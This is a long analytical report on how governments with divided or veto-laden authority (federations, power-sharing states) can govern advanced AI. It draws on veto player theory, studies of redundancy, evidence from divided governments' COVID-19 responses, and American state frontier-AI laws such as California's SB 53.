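# Governing advanced AI in states with divided and veto-laden authority

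## Divided and veto-laden government: who can act and who can block

The governance of advanced AI consists of the laws, regulators, court rulings and voluntary commitments that societies use to try to limit the harm it might do. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) that companies build on them. Companies that train such models are called frontier developers. Most are American or Chinese, so nearly every other government has to deal with systems from abroad.

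To respond to a danger from an advanced AI system, a government first has to notice it, perhaps by testing the model, from a report the developer files, or from the news. It then has to decide on a measure, such as a duty to test before release or an order to withdraw a model. Finally, it has to enforce the measure with inspectors, fines, or a court order that the company will obey. Each step can fail even if the others succeed. For example, a parliament can pass a careful statute but never appoint the regulator who should apply it.

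In many countries no single authority can take all three steps. Some split power between central and regional governments, some give several parties or communities a right to block decisions, and a few do both. The United States, Belgium, Northern Ireland, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Lebanon are all examples, though they have little else in common. Hardly any research directly addresses how such arrangements affect AI governance. The relevant theories come from studies of farm prices, regional subsidies, health reform and aircraft engines, so applying them to AI is an inference.

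### Federalism, separation of powers and power-sharing

Federalism divides authority by territory between a central government and regional ones, each holding powers that the other cannot simply take away. Where there is also a supranational body above them, such as the European Union, political scientists speak of multi-level government. Federations differ a good deal in how far the levels depend on one another. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, contrasted an American model with a German one. American voters elect the president and both houses of Congress directly, and the federal government can send its own officials into any state, so it can make and carry out federal law without the consent of state governments. In West Germany, the upper house, the Bundesrat, consisted of the governments of the regions (the Länder). All important federal legislation needed a majority there,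 and the Länder then administered most of it.

Separation of powers divides authority within a single level of government, among a legislature, an executive and the courts. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) compares Greece, where the one-chamber parliament can change the law on its own, with the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must all agree unless two-thirds of each house votes to override the president.

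Power-sharing divides authority among communities, usually defined by language, religion or nationality, that do not trust one another to govern alone. The political scientist Arend Lijphart gave the standard account, which has four elements. Leaders of all the main communities govern together in a grand coalition. Each community can veto decisions that affect its vital interests. Communities receive seats, civil-service posts and public money in proportion to their size, and each runs its own internal affairs, especially schooling. Lijphart argued that majority rule in a deeply divided society can keep the smaller community out of office permanently, and that people who can never win have little reason to accept the state. Critics, most famously Donald Horowitz, answer that guaranteed shares reward politicians who appeal only to their own side, which prolongs the division. Nobody designed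 these vetoes with technology in mind, but an assessment of the harm from a slow AI law in such a state should also consider that the veto may help keep civil peace.

The three arrangements overlap (Belgium is a federation and also shares power between language groups), so a constitution's label is less informative than it seems. It is more useful to ask whether each authority can act without the others and whether it can stop them from acting. Governments have concurrent authority when each may act on the same matter without the others' consent. A veto player is a person, party or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. An American state legislature has concurrent authority but no veto, because it can pass an AI law without federal consent but cannot stop Congress from passing one. Congress can override the state's law, which is called preemption.

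### Delay, regulatory arbitrage and redundancy

Three claims about divided authority recur, and all could be true at once. One, the delay claim, is that when many actors must agree, the response to a new danger is late, weakened, or never made. Evidence for it would be a case in which officials had noticed a danger and a measure had been proposed, but an identifiable veto player held it up while a less divided state acted.

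Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under a weaker or slower regulator. Some fear that when governments act separately, frontier developers will do this with their offices, data centres or product launches. Even without moving, a company may persuade a legislature to soften its bill by making a believable threat to leave. This effect is hard to observe because companies also make threats they would never carry out.

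According to the redundancy claim, the same freedom to act separately is a safeguard, because when more than one authority can do a task, one can act if another fails. If the national parliament does nothing, a region may pass a law; if one regulator overlooks a danger, another may spot it. This freedom also makes arbitrage possible, since a state that may go further than its neighbours may also do less.

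### Veto players on a line

Tsebelis's theory of veto players is the most exact account of delay. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, proposed comparing political systems by how easily each can change a policy, rather than by type (presidential or parliamentary, one chamber or two). Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, treats the theory as the main theoretical competitor to Lijphart's classification of democracies, which is drawn from observed patterns.

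To illustrate the theory, suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly the law controls advanced AI, where 0 is no control and 10 is a complete ban. Three veto players must all agree to any change. Their preferred points are 2, 5 and 8, and each prefers policies closer to its own point. The status quo, which stays in force if they cannot agree, is at 4.

The player at 2 is two steps from the status quo at 4, so it would accept anything between 0 and 4. The player at 5 is one step away and would accept anything between 4 and 6. The player at 8 would accept anything above 4. No policy is both below 4 and above it, so nothing changes. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that can defeat the status quo its winset, and here the winset is empty.

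Now suppose events move the status quo from 4 to 1 without anyone amending the law. This could happen if legislators wrote a rule for weaker systems, such as a duty to test every model above a certain size, and smaller models can now do the same things, so the rule controls very little. The player at 2 would accept anything between 1 and 3, the player at 5 anything between 1 and 9, and the player at 8 anything above 1. All three would accept any point between 1 and 3, so a reform can pass.

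The reform does not return policy to 4, because the player at 2 is closer to the new status quo of 1 than to 4 and would block the move. A smaller shock would have produced no reform. Had the status quo slipped only to 3, it would still have been between the outermost players, at 2 and 8, and any change would have moved it further from one of them. The same holds for every status quo between 2 and 8. For AI this suggests, though only by analogy, that the slow erosion of a rule may be harder to respond to than a sudden failure, because a decline from 4 to 2 stays within the range where the players cannot agree on any change.

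Adding veto players does not always make change harder. Removing the player at 5 changes neither result, because anything that both 2 and 8 accept is also acceptable to 5. Tsebelis says that the outer players "absorb" such a player. Ten more players between 2 and 8 would make no difference either, but one at 0.5 would block reform even after the shock, because that player prefers the status quo of 1 to anything above it. If the players at 2 and 8 stood at 4 and 6 instead, a status quo of 1 would lose to anything between 1 and 7, and the three could restore the old level of control or go well beyond it. A country with five like-minded veto players may therefore move faster than one with two hostile ones. Tsebelis's general propositions are a little weaker and hold in any number of dimensions. An additional veto player never enlarges the winset, and neither does moving a player further away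 along the same line.

In practice, veto players are mostly parties and chambers, whose members disagree among themselves. Once a law covers more than one issue, a divided body may accept some changes that a united one would refuse. Tsebelis borrows a measure of internal spread from social choice theory, the radius *r* of a small central region called the yolk. If the centre of that region lies at distance *d* from the status quo, everything that a majority of the body could accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. A perfectly united party has an *r* of zero. So when several parties must agree, policy is more stable if they are disciplined, while loose parties leave some room for incremental change. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's large health reform plan failed and small changes passed later. The case fits the theory, but Tsebelis chose it as an illustration, and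 one failed bill has many possible explanations.

Who counts as a veto player can depend on the legal route a government takes, and a government blocked on one route may be able to use another. Tsebelis gives an example from France, when the Socialist François Mitterrand was president and the right held parliament. The right-wing majority tried to legislate by government ordinance, which needed the president's signature, and Mitterrand refused to sign. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which the president could not veto.

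The European example is larger. Under the Luxembourg compromise the member states had made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 brought in qualified majority voting, under which no government could block a measure alone. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and Tsebelis notes that Europe completed its single market within five years. This is about as close as the literature comes to an experiment in removing vetoes, but it is imperfect because the governments that gave up their veto over the single market presumably wanted a single market already.

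Tsebelis deliberately takes no side on whether stability is good, since people will want a system that protects the status quo if they like it and one that can change it if they dislike it. He prefers the term "default solution" to "status quo" because failure to agree sometimes leads to something other than the old policy. The default may be much worse than the old policy, and then the capacity to decide becomes valuable. A rule that fixes what happens when the parties fail to agree can therefore matter as much as the vetoes themselves, as it does in treaties. Tsebelis also expects that when the legislature cannot act, judges or officials may in effect legislate, or the government or even the regime may fall. So a veto in parliament does not prove that the state as a whole will stay passive, although what judges and officials can do depends on the laws they already have.

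### The joint-decision trap

Veto player theory treats each decision by itself. Scharpf studied governments that have agreed once and must go on agreeing. His joint-decision trap is the tendency to keep outdated policies where member governments must agree to any change in the central government's rules. He argued that the trap arises when central decisions depend directly on the member governments' agreement and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so.

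Requiring unanimity has different effects before and after a first agreement, because the result of failed talks changes. Before any joint policy exists, a government that refuses to sign keeps its own policy, so a first agreement has to offer every party something. This explains the optimism of the early years in both German federalism and European integration. After the first agreement, refusal leaves the common policy in force, so one government that still benefits from it can block a change that all the others want. As circumstances change, the policy fits them less and less well, and nobody has the power to correct it. Economists often praise unanimity because no change can leave anyone worse off. Scharpf replied that this holds for a single decision but not for a series of them.

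German regional aid is his clearest case. By the early 1970s the federal government and the Länder had agreed on economic criteria, backed by sophisticated econometrics, for choosing which areas would receive industrial subsidies. Most of these areas were rural or lay along the border with the East. After 1974 a recession hit the old industrial regions, and unemployment there rose well above the level in many of the subsidised rural areas. The recipients would not agree to redistribute the money, but they accepted extra programmes alongside the old subsidies, paid for with additional federal money. These went first to regions dependent on car-making, and later to the Saar, steel towns and Bremen. By the end the programmes contradicted one another and had revived the competition between regions for mobile firms that the original scheme was meant to stop.

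The governments caught in the trap did respond, late and expensively, by adding new measures to old ones they could not remove, so "paralysis" is not quite the right word for it. The attempt at a common education plan ended worse. It needed the consent of nine of the eleven prime ministers of the Länder. While negotiators produced ever weaker drafts, existing school policies stayed in place, and public enthusiasm and money ran out. The parties gave up in 1982.

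Scharpf also found that specialist ministries settled on near-unanimous decisions even where the law allowed majority votes. Länder that would have gained from siding with the federal government declined to do so until almost all the others agreed. A formal change in voting rules may therefore achieve less than the history of the single market suggests. The evidence from the two cases may conflict because their members differed in how much they already wanted the result.

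A further danger arises where the common rules also forbid members to act alone. A federation creating a single market has to stop its members from legislating separately, since separate laws would split the market again. If the members then cannot agree on a common measure, they can no longer deal with the problem individually either. Scharpf concluded that such a system may solve problems less well than smaller states that have fewer resources but are free to act. For AI, a centre that needs every member's consent to act, combined with members who may not act without the centre, is a greater concern than divided authority itself. American federalism meets neither of Scharpf's conditions, because Congress can legislate without the state governments. A federal statute that barred state AI laws without replacing them would still leave a similar gap.

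Joint decisions also depend on how members deal with one another. Scharpf distinguished problem solving, in which the parties appeal to common values, from bargaining, in which each pursues its own interest and expects compensation, and from confrontation, in which each relies on power. Under unanimity, confrontation mostly benefits whoever prefers the status quo. Joint decisions work tolerably as long as problem solving prevails, but in both Germany and the European Community bargaining had taken over. His evidence comes from spending programmes, where compensation is easy because the parties are already dividing up money. His cases don't show whether rival governments would bargain in the same way over the safety testing of an AI model, where there may be nothing to share out.

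### Landau's case for duplication

The argument for redundancy in government goes back to Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration who in 1969 defended duplication and overlap against reformers who wanted to eliminate both. Landau opens with a flight that had rudder trouble. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate, and explained afterwards that a commercial airliner is reliable because it is a very redundant system.

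Landau argued that an organisation can be more reliable than any of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on a blog about American military procurement, reprints the central passage and illustrates the opposite case. If a process has 100 indispensable steps and each works 99% of the time, the process succeeds only 36.6% of the time. By contrast, if a part fails one time in ten and a second part can do its job, both fail one time in a hundred; with a third, all fail one time in a thousand. Each added part costs about the same and divides the risk by ten, which is what Landau meant by saying that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability.

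His second argument is about noticing danger. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him as saying that an organisation with the absolute minimum of parts could not detect its own errors. With only one body doing the job, there is nothing to compare its work with. The blog's example is rocket launches. The Pentagon was paying over $400 million on average for a launch, and nobody could be sure that this was too much until SpaceX offered one for under $100 million. A second AI regulator might similarly expose a lax first one, even if it never issued an order.

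Engineers and political scientists have both found problems with this picture. Redundant systems need a mechanism to decide which part is in charge, and that mechanism can fail. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes the 1989 British Midland crash near Kegworth. Investigators think that one of the aircraft's two engines caught fire and that the warning system, which had no duplicate, was miswired, so the pilot shut down the good engine. Governments face a similar problem whenever two authorities each believe the other is responsible. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier work took the behaviour of agencies as given. In Ting's model, agencies choose how hard to work and may want something different from the politicians who set their task, so each may leave the job to the others.

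Reacting too much is also a problem. Bednar (2012) writes in *Redundancy* that the safeguards holding a federation together may impose penalties too rarely, which encourages members to cheat, or too often, which wears out their patience. Weighing redundancy against vetoes requires counting both kinds of mistake.

### Approvals in series and in parallel

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares organisations by two kinds of error, rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. In a hierarchy a proposal must pass every level in turn, while in a polyarchy any one of several units can accept it alone. Committees fall in between, and the paper also examines what level of consensus they should require.

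Suppose four bodies, say two chambers, an executive and a regional government, decide independently whether to back a measure. Each backs a good measure with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.1. If all four must agree, a good measure passes about 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and a bad one 0.01% of the time (0.1⁴). If any one may act alone, a measure fails only when all four reject it, so a good measure passes 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.2⁴) and a bad one 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

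| Approvals needed, out of four | Good measure goes through | Bad measure goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Four (series) | 41.0% | 0.01% |
| Three | 81.9% | 0.4% |
| Two | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| One (parallel) | 99.8% | 34.4% |

Both extremes have large drawbacks. Going from three required approvals to four loses 41 good measures in every hundred and stops about one bad measure in 280. If good and bad proposals are equally common, this change is worthwhile only when adopting a bad measure does about 114 times as much harm as missing a good one. Going from two approvals to one gains fewer than three good measures in a hundred and lets in 29 more bad ones, so it is worthwhile only when missing a good measure is at least eleven times as harmful as adopting a bad one. A ratio of eleven is plausible for a response to a possible catastrophe, but probably far too high for routine product rules.

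The model leaves out things that matter for AI. It counts a measure as adopted when one body acts, although a regional law may bind only the companies that do business in that region. It ignores delay, so an approval that takes three years counts the same as one that takes a week. It also assumes that the four bodies want the same thing and sometimes misjudge it, whereas Tsebelis's players, such as the one at 2 on the line who rejects a stricter rule, judge correctly but want different things. When vetoes reflect real conflicts of interest, a probability of 0.8 is too high, and the chance that all four agree may stay near zero for years and then jump after a shock.

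The assumption most likely to fail is that the bodies err independently. Downer gives the classic case from aviation. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after volcanic ash clogged them. The aircraft could fly relatively safely on one engine, and the industry had thought the loss of all four so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In June 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 received a number too large for it to handle, shut down and handed control to its backup, which ran the same software and shut down a few milliseconds later.

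Errors of this sort distort the calculations for vetoes as well as for redundancy. Suppose that half the time the four bodies judge independently, as before, and half the time they all follow one shared judgement, which approves a good measure with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.1. The chance that none of them acts on a good measure rises from 0.16% to about 10%, and the chance that all four approve a bad one rises from 0.01% to about 5%. Even if they share a judgement only one time in ten, the chance that all of them miss a good measure is thirteen times what the independent calculation gives. If they always judge alike, the number of bodies and the voting rule make no difference.

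AI regulators may reach similar judgments because they all rely on tests that a model's developer ran and chose to publish, hire from the same small pool of specialists, or hear from the same lobbyists. If the developer's tests miss a dangerous ability, the national, regional and foreign regulators who rely on them will miss it too. A regulator with its own access to the model has at least a chance of catching it.

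## What the COVID-19 pandemic showed about divided governments in an emergency

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-measured test of how quickly divided governments respond to danger. Most of the evidence behind theories of vetoes consists of single cases, such as German regional aid or Clinton's health plan, but in early 2020 nearly every government faced the same virus within weeks of one another, and researchers recorded what each one did day by day. The most widely used record, the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, codes measures such as school and workplace closures and limits on gatherings and travel, and combines them into an index from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (the strictest possible).

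Researchers have used these data to answer different questions: who had the authority to act, how strict the rules became, how soon they came and how many people died. A country can do well on one measure and badly on another, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between the studies.

### Federations and unitary states

*Federal Institutions and Strategic Policy Responses to COVID-19 Pandemic* (Shvetsova, VanDusky-Allen and colleagues, 2021) compared restrictions in 73 countries, 19 of them federations, from 24 January to 24 April 2020. The study scored fifteen kinds of measure, from border closures to compulsory masks, on an index from 0 to 1 for more than 1,660 states and provinces. Where national and regional rules differed, it counted the stricter one. On 24 April, roughly when restrictions peaked worldwide, federations averaged 0.69 and other countries 0.56. Rules made by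 regional governments alone scored 0.28 in federations and 0.02 elsewhere.

In a lecture reported in *Research suggests the strength of democracy in times of crisis* (Micale, 2022), Shvetsova argued that redundancy made federations more likely to notice warnings and respond, because several authorities received them.

The data may also show governments leaving unpopular decisions to each other. Among the federations, the strictness of national rules and of regional rules had a correlation of about −0.5, so where one level did a lot, the other tended to do less. The states may have made up for an inactive national government, or one level may have held back because the other had already acted. Shvetsova and colleagues argue that each level had good reason to leave the restrictions to the other, because closing businesses loses votes. National governments did contribute a smaller share of the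 restrictions when their next election was near, and the United States, with a presidential election seven months away, had one of the least active national governments. But the comparison covers a single day, so it cannot show which explanation is right, and Shvetsova and colleagues call their evidence only suggestive. It also does not measure speed, because a federation that acted three weeks late would score as well as a prompt one if it had caught up by 24 April.

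State governments also had limits as a backup to national ones. Greer, Fonseca and colleagues (2022), in *Institutions and the politics of agency in COVID-19 response*, studied Brazil, India and the United States from March to September 2020. They found that in each country the national leadership failed and the states had to compensate without the resources to do it. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, fired his health minister in April 2020 and lost the next one within a month, while publicly opposing governors who imposed social distancing. The governors could still issue orders, but federal grants paid for much of the states' health care. Greer and colleagues trace the failures to national executives who faced few constraints, so in these cases more vetoes in the national government might have helped.

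There is less evidence on how quickly governments acted. In *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, Hallerberg and Wehner (2025) examined when 188 countries locked down and found that democracies did so faster than autocracies. This counts against the idea that constraints on leaders always slow them down, but the study does not compare federations with unitary states.

*Patterns of Democracy Matter in the COVID-19 Crisis*, by Bandelow, Hassenteufel and Hornung, compares France, where authority is concentrated, with Germany, where it is divided. In France, President Macron took the main decisions in a defence council that he chaired, and he ordered all schools and universities to close on 12 March 2020. Most German Länder closed theirs slightly later that month. Germany moved well before France on masks. The city of Jena made them compulsory in some public places on 6 April and recorded no new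 infections in the first days afterwards. The first Länder followed later that month, whereas France made masks compulsory only from 20 July, and then only in some regions. Two countries are too few to settle whether divided authority helps or hinders in an emergency, but Jena's experiment gave other authorities an example to copy.

Both countries ran short of masks at the start, for reasons that fit their constitutions. France had held 714 million masks three years earlier, but the central authorities destroyed most of them as outdated or substandard, leaving 117 million for the whole country. Nobody else was in a position to correct that mistake. In Germany nobody was sure whether federal agencies, the Länder, hospitals or medical associations were supposed to keep a stock, so they could each assume that another was responsible.

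### How long the vetoes gave way

Kleider and Toubeau (2024), in *Evaluating Territorial Authority over Policy Responses to the Crisis*, tracked who could decide on closures and restrictions in 13 democracies during 2020. A country scored 0 if its regions could neither tighten nor loosen the national rules, and 3 if they set the rules themselves and the national government only offered guidance. A separate scale recorded how far the two levels had to decide together. Power moved towards national governments in the first wave, drifted back to the regions in the summer when cases fell, and moved towards national governments again in the autumn, though less far. Where the constitution ruled out centralisation, governments tended to rely on institutions that encouraged them to coordinate. Where parties were fighting over the response and regions held strong powers, regions often obstructed the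 national government.

Jahn (2023), in *Politics and corona lockdown regulations in 35 highly advanced democracies*, tested veto player theory on the first wave. Constitutional checks hardly mattered while governments were imposing lockdowns, but veto players had a strong influence once governments began to lift them. Plümper and Neumayer, in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, found a similar pattern over a longer period, using the daily Oxford index for 26 European democracies. Political factors had no systematic effect on strictness in the first wave, but from late October 2020 to May 2021, governments divided among more parties had looser rules and governments that faced a more divided opposition had stricter ones.

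Plümper and Neumayer give two reasons why political parties argued little over pandemic measures in spring 2020. Nobody yet knew which measures worked, so governments relied on experts and had few alternatives to argue about. Voters also rallied behind whoever was in office, so opposition parties had little to gain by objecting. Both effects faded over the summer.

Their results and Jahn's may both arise because vetoes help keep existing policy in place, whether strict or loose, though neither study tests this explanation. In May 2020 the existing policy was lockdown, and a veto could delay its end. By October it was the looser regime of the summer, and a coalition partner could block a return to strict rules.

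Politics did have some influence during the first wave. According to *Qualitative comparative analysis of policies implemented by 26 European countries*, countries with fewer than 4.5 effective parties (a count that weights parties by size) and a majority government were more inclined to lock down. This seems to conflict with Plümper and Neumayer's finding, but a lockdown is the most drastic measure available, and a fragmented government might hesitate over it while agreeing to all milder measures.

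It is also unclear how much of the speed in March 2020 came from veto players agreeing because of the shock, and how much came from emergency laws that removed some of them from the decision. In France, an emergency health law passed in late March let the government adopt many measures by decree, bypassing parliament. In Germany, a law passed the same month let the federal health ministry take protective measures. Parliaments still had to pass these laws, and the shock made them much more willing to do so.

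### What coordination depended on

Not every country centralised, and some left their regions to manage alone. In *What Determines the Responses of Multi-Level States to Crises?*, a later article on the same 13 democracies, Kleider and Toubeau (2026) examined why. They divided 2020 into four phases, giving 52 cases, and classified each case as coordination, centralisation or non-coordination (regions setting policy without the centre's influence).

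Their method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, scores each case from 0 to 1 on how fully it shows an outcome and each possible condition for it. To test whether a condition is necessary, researchers take the smaller of the condition and outcome scores in each case, add these up and divide by the sum of the outcome scores. A country that scores 0.8 on coordination (the outcome) and 0.6 on shared institutions (the condition) adds 0.6 to the numerator and 0.8 to the denominator. By convention, researchers call the condition necessary if the result is at least 0.9.

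From March to December 2020, institutions that give regions a formal say in national decisions, such as an upper house of regional governments, scored 0.904 as a condition for coordinating rather than centralising. This only just passes, and the score falls to 0.873 when January and February are included. The result is firmer for the countries that failed to coordinate, which were the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Disagreement between national and regional governing parties over whether to protect the economy or contain the virus scored 0.94 as a condition for that failure for the whole year. So the American states acted alone at least partly because their governing parties disagreed with Washington's about the virus, and a different constitution might not have changed that.

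Shared institutions did not guarantee coordination either. Switzerland had them and still centralised, possibly because bargaining among its many cantons would have been slow. Germany coordinated throughout the year, and the Länder agreed on measures at regular conferences with the federal government. Yet Reus and Nelles (2022) found substantial differences in how long the 16 Länder closed restaurants, bars, dance clubs, cinemas, gyms and gambling halls during the two shutdowns. Critics called such variation incoherent, though it may also have reflected local conditions. Kuhn and Morlino (2021), in *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis*, found less legal and political conflict in Germany between March and August 2020 than in Italy, which is less decentralised. They attribute this to Germany's institutions and political culture.

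The wider record is just as mixed. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*, a review of pandemic responses around the world, links the autonomy of Australia's states to fewer cases and deaths. Australia also set up a National Cabinet to coordinate the states. In Nigeria, conflicting federal and state rules caused political friction.

Kleider and Toubeau (2026) found that strong regional identities did not explain failures to coordinate, which is mildly encouraging for countries with deep communal divisions. But their sample includes neither Bosnia and Herzegovina nor Lebanon, and Plümper and Neumayer left out the semi-democratic states of the Balkans. These studies offer little evidence about places where ethnic or religious communities can block the national government itself.

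### Deaths, and a problem with the numbers

Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, are the most critical of federations. They combined the Oxford data for 2020 with the Regional Authority Index, which measures how much power regions hold, for 80 countries. They expected friction between levels of government to produce long periods without policy change followed by sudden jumps. They tested this with L-kurtosis, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.123 for a normal distribution and higher when most days bring almost no change and a few bring a great deal. Countries with weak regions averaged 0.86 and countries with strong ones 0.85, so policy moved in jumps in both groups, with no visible difference between them.

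The reported gap in COVID-19 deaths between countries with strong regions and those with weak ones may largely reflect population, since the figures look like total deaths in thousands and federations tend to be populous. The reported averages are 69.2 deaths per thousand people in countries with strong regions and 4.5 in those with weak ones. Without the United States, Brazil and India, the first average falls to 38.5, still more than eight times the second. The figures cannot be rates, because the American figure is 351, which would mean that more than a third of the population died in 2020.

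The regressions link greater regional authority to more cases and more deaths. They control for population density and the share of people over 65, but not for population size. If they use the same figures, they have the same problem. This study is therefore weak evidence that federalism increased deaths.

Shafi and Mallinson suggest that party rivalry slows policymaking but not implementation, while federalism complicates both. If so, a divided country might issue its orders on time and then fail to carry them out.

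### Belgium's nine health ministers

Belgium is a fairly good example of a divided government. It had about 11 million inhabitants and nine ministers with some responsibility for health. The Brussels Times' *Here’s why Belgium has nine health ministers* attributes the number to the country's language communities and to six state reforms, each of which moved powers away from the federal government.

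The problem had been foreseen. The OECD, which evaluated the Belgian response, notes that the national risk assessment had identified infectious disease as a danger before the pandemic. The legal scholar Reybrouck recounts that in 2006 the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, held that health crises were not the federal government's responsibility alone. It recommended that the federal government make a formal cooperation agreement with the Communities, and possibly the Regions.

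Belgium quickly put its COVID-19 response under national direction. According to Healthy Belgium's official account, *Consultative bodies and crisis units*, the authorities declared the federal phase of crisis management on 12 March 2020. The National Security Council, normally made up of the prime minister and the deputy prime ministers, added the heads of the regional and community governments and took the policy decisions. From October, according to the same account, these decisions passed to the Consultative Committee, where every government has a seat. The federal government that spring was a minority cabinet with temporary special powers. *Europe versus coronavirus*, a series written during the first wave by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, presented Belgium as a case of successful crisis management despite its political fragility.

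Execution went worse. SGI (2021), a country report from a German foundation's project on the quality of government, found that having so many ministers had hindered the response. Belgium protected hospital capacity to the detriment of care homes, where infected residents died without access to a hospital. Contact tracing, communication with doctors and the purchase of masks all fell short. Centralised France also had a mask shortage, so Belgium's nine ministers cannot be the whole explanation. The Belgian evidence suggests that poor coordination between services was more to blame than anyone's refusal to agree.

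### How far the comparison with AI holds

No comparable data exist on responses to AI incidents, so these findings apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy is weakest on how governments learn of the danger. Health authorities counted infections and deaths daily, place by place. *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) could therefore measure how long the governments of 124 countries took to impose their first restrictions after their first confirmed case. A dangerous event involving an AI system may appear first in the developer's private records, and the public may never learn the date. Comparisons of response times would then have no agreed starting point.

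The case for having several governments watch for the same danger is also weaker when AI incidents are hidden. Several governments noticed the virus because their own hospitals were filling up. A regional government has no similar way to notice a problem with a model that runs in a data centre elsewhere, unless the company has to report to it.

Regions in 2020 also had much of what they needed to act, including hospitals, schools and public health powers. Closing a city's bars partly protected that city even if its neighbours stayed open. A region might likewise ban the local use of an AI product, but it could do little about software that people elsewhere use to attack its computer networks. Such attacks can cross a border in seconds, which strengthens the argument for acting nationally or internationally. Kleider and Toubeau limit their 2024 findings to crises that affect a large part of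 a country and cannot be isolated. A widespread AI-driven attack might qualify, but a harmful chatbot used by a few thousand people probably would not.

The political conditions could differ even more. In March 2020 people could see the danger, and leaders gained popularity by acting. Shafi and Mallinson warn that their results may not carry over to crises that are less visible, less urgent or less uncertain. Experts disagree about AI risk and its worst harms have yet to happen, so the politics look more like those of autumn 2020, when parties had begun to contest the measures and divided governments adopted looser ones. If so, vetoes would delay action on AI more than they delayed the first lockdowns. One difference favours faster action on AI, because a lockdown hurt nearly every voter at once, while an order to withdraw a model would fall mainly on one company and its customers.

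A sufficiently alarming AI incident might still lead veto holders to stop blocking action for a few weeks, as they did in 2020. Governments could use that time only if they already had people able to carry out their decisions. For infectious disease they had hospitals, laboratories and public health offices, even if these were badly coordinated. An AI regulator with no staff who understand the models could not fix that shortage in a month, even with a united cabinet.

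## United States: state AI laws and the attempts to override them

As of December 2026, no federal statute governs the safety of frontier models, so American states are setting their own rules, as many did during the pandemic in 2020. California, New York and Illinois each have a frontier safety law. Republican leaders in Washington have tried since 2025 to override such laws, but Congress has failed to pass an override, just as it has failed to pass a safety law.

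### Where a federal law can fail

A federal bill has to get past the House, the Senate and the president. The House passes bills by simple majority, but a bill normally has to get through a committee first, and the majority party's leaders then decide whether the whole House will vote on it. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster a bill by keeping debate open indefinitely, and ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so most laws need votes from both. Congress rarely reaches the two-thirds majorities needed to override a president's veto.

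The Senate can avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, a procedure for passing tax and spending bills by simple majority. Each provision must have a real effect on the budget, so a rule about testing AI models would not qualify unless its drafters tied it to taxes or spending.

A state needs only its own legislature and governor to pass an AI law, and that law stands until Congress preempts it. This favours the states, because their laws stay in force whenever the House, the Senate and the president cannot agree, whatever the disagreement is about.

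*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that under Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate in a field. It must also have a federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved. Congress has usually created such a scheme when preempting state laws, because working out the federal rule helped it decide which state rules to remove. A president acting alone cannot cancel a state AI law, but he can ask a court to strike it down or try to pressure the state by withholding money.

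### What the states passed

In 2024, Colorado enacted the first broad state AI law, which targeted discrimination by systems that help make "consequential" decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, health care or education. Developers had to document these systems, and the act provided for assessments of racial, gender and political bias. A developer that did not take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination would be liable. The act put duties on developers before anyone had used their products, whereas ordinary discrimination law mostly applies to employers or landlords after the harm has occurred.

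Governor Jared Polis signed the act but had doubts about its breadth, and in August 2025 he called a special session to amend it. Lawmakers could not agree on amendments, so they postponed the start date to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 they replaced the act with a narrower one. Almost no other state had followed Colorado by then. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed its version until it did little more than confirm that existing discrimination law applies to AI, ban the intentional use of AI to violate constitutional rights, and require state agencies to disclose their use of AI.

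California tried to address a different danger, that a very capable model could help cause a disaster. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass harm and keep a way to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued those who failed to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat like the majority in both houses, vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year after the veto he signed a milder bill, SB 53.

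SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to prevent one, how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how they decide whether to use a model internally or release it. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model it releases, covering intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, though most kinds count only if they cause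 actual harm. The law protects employees who report dangers against retaliation.

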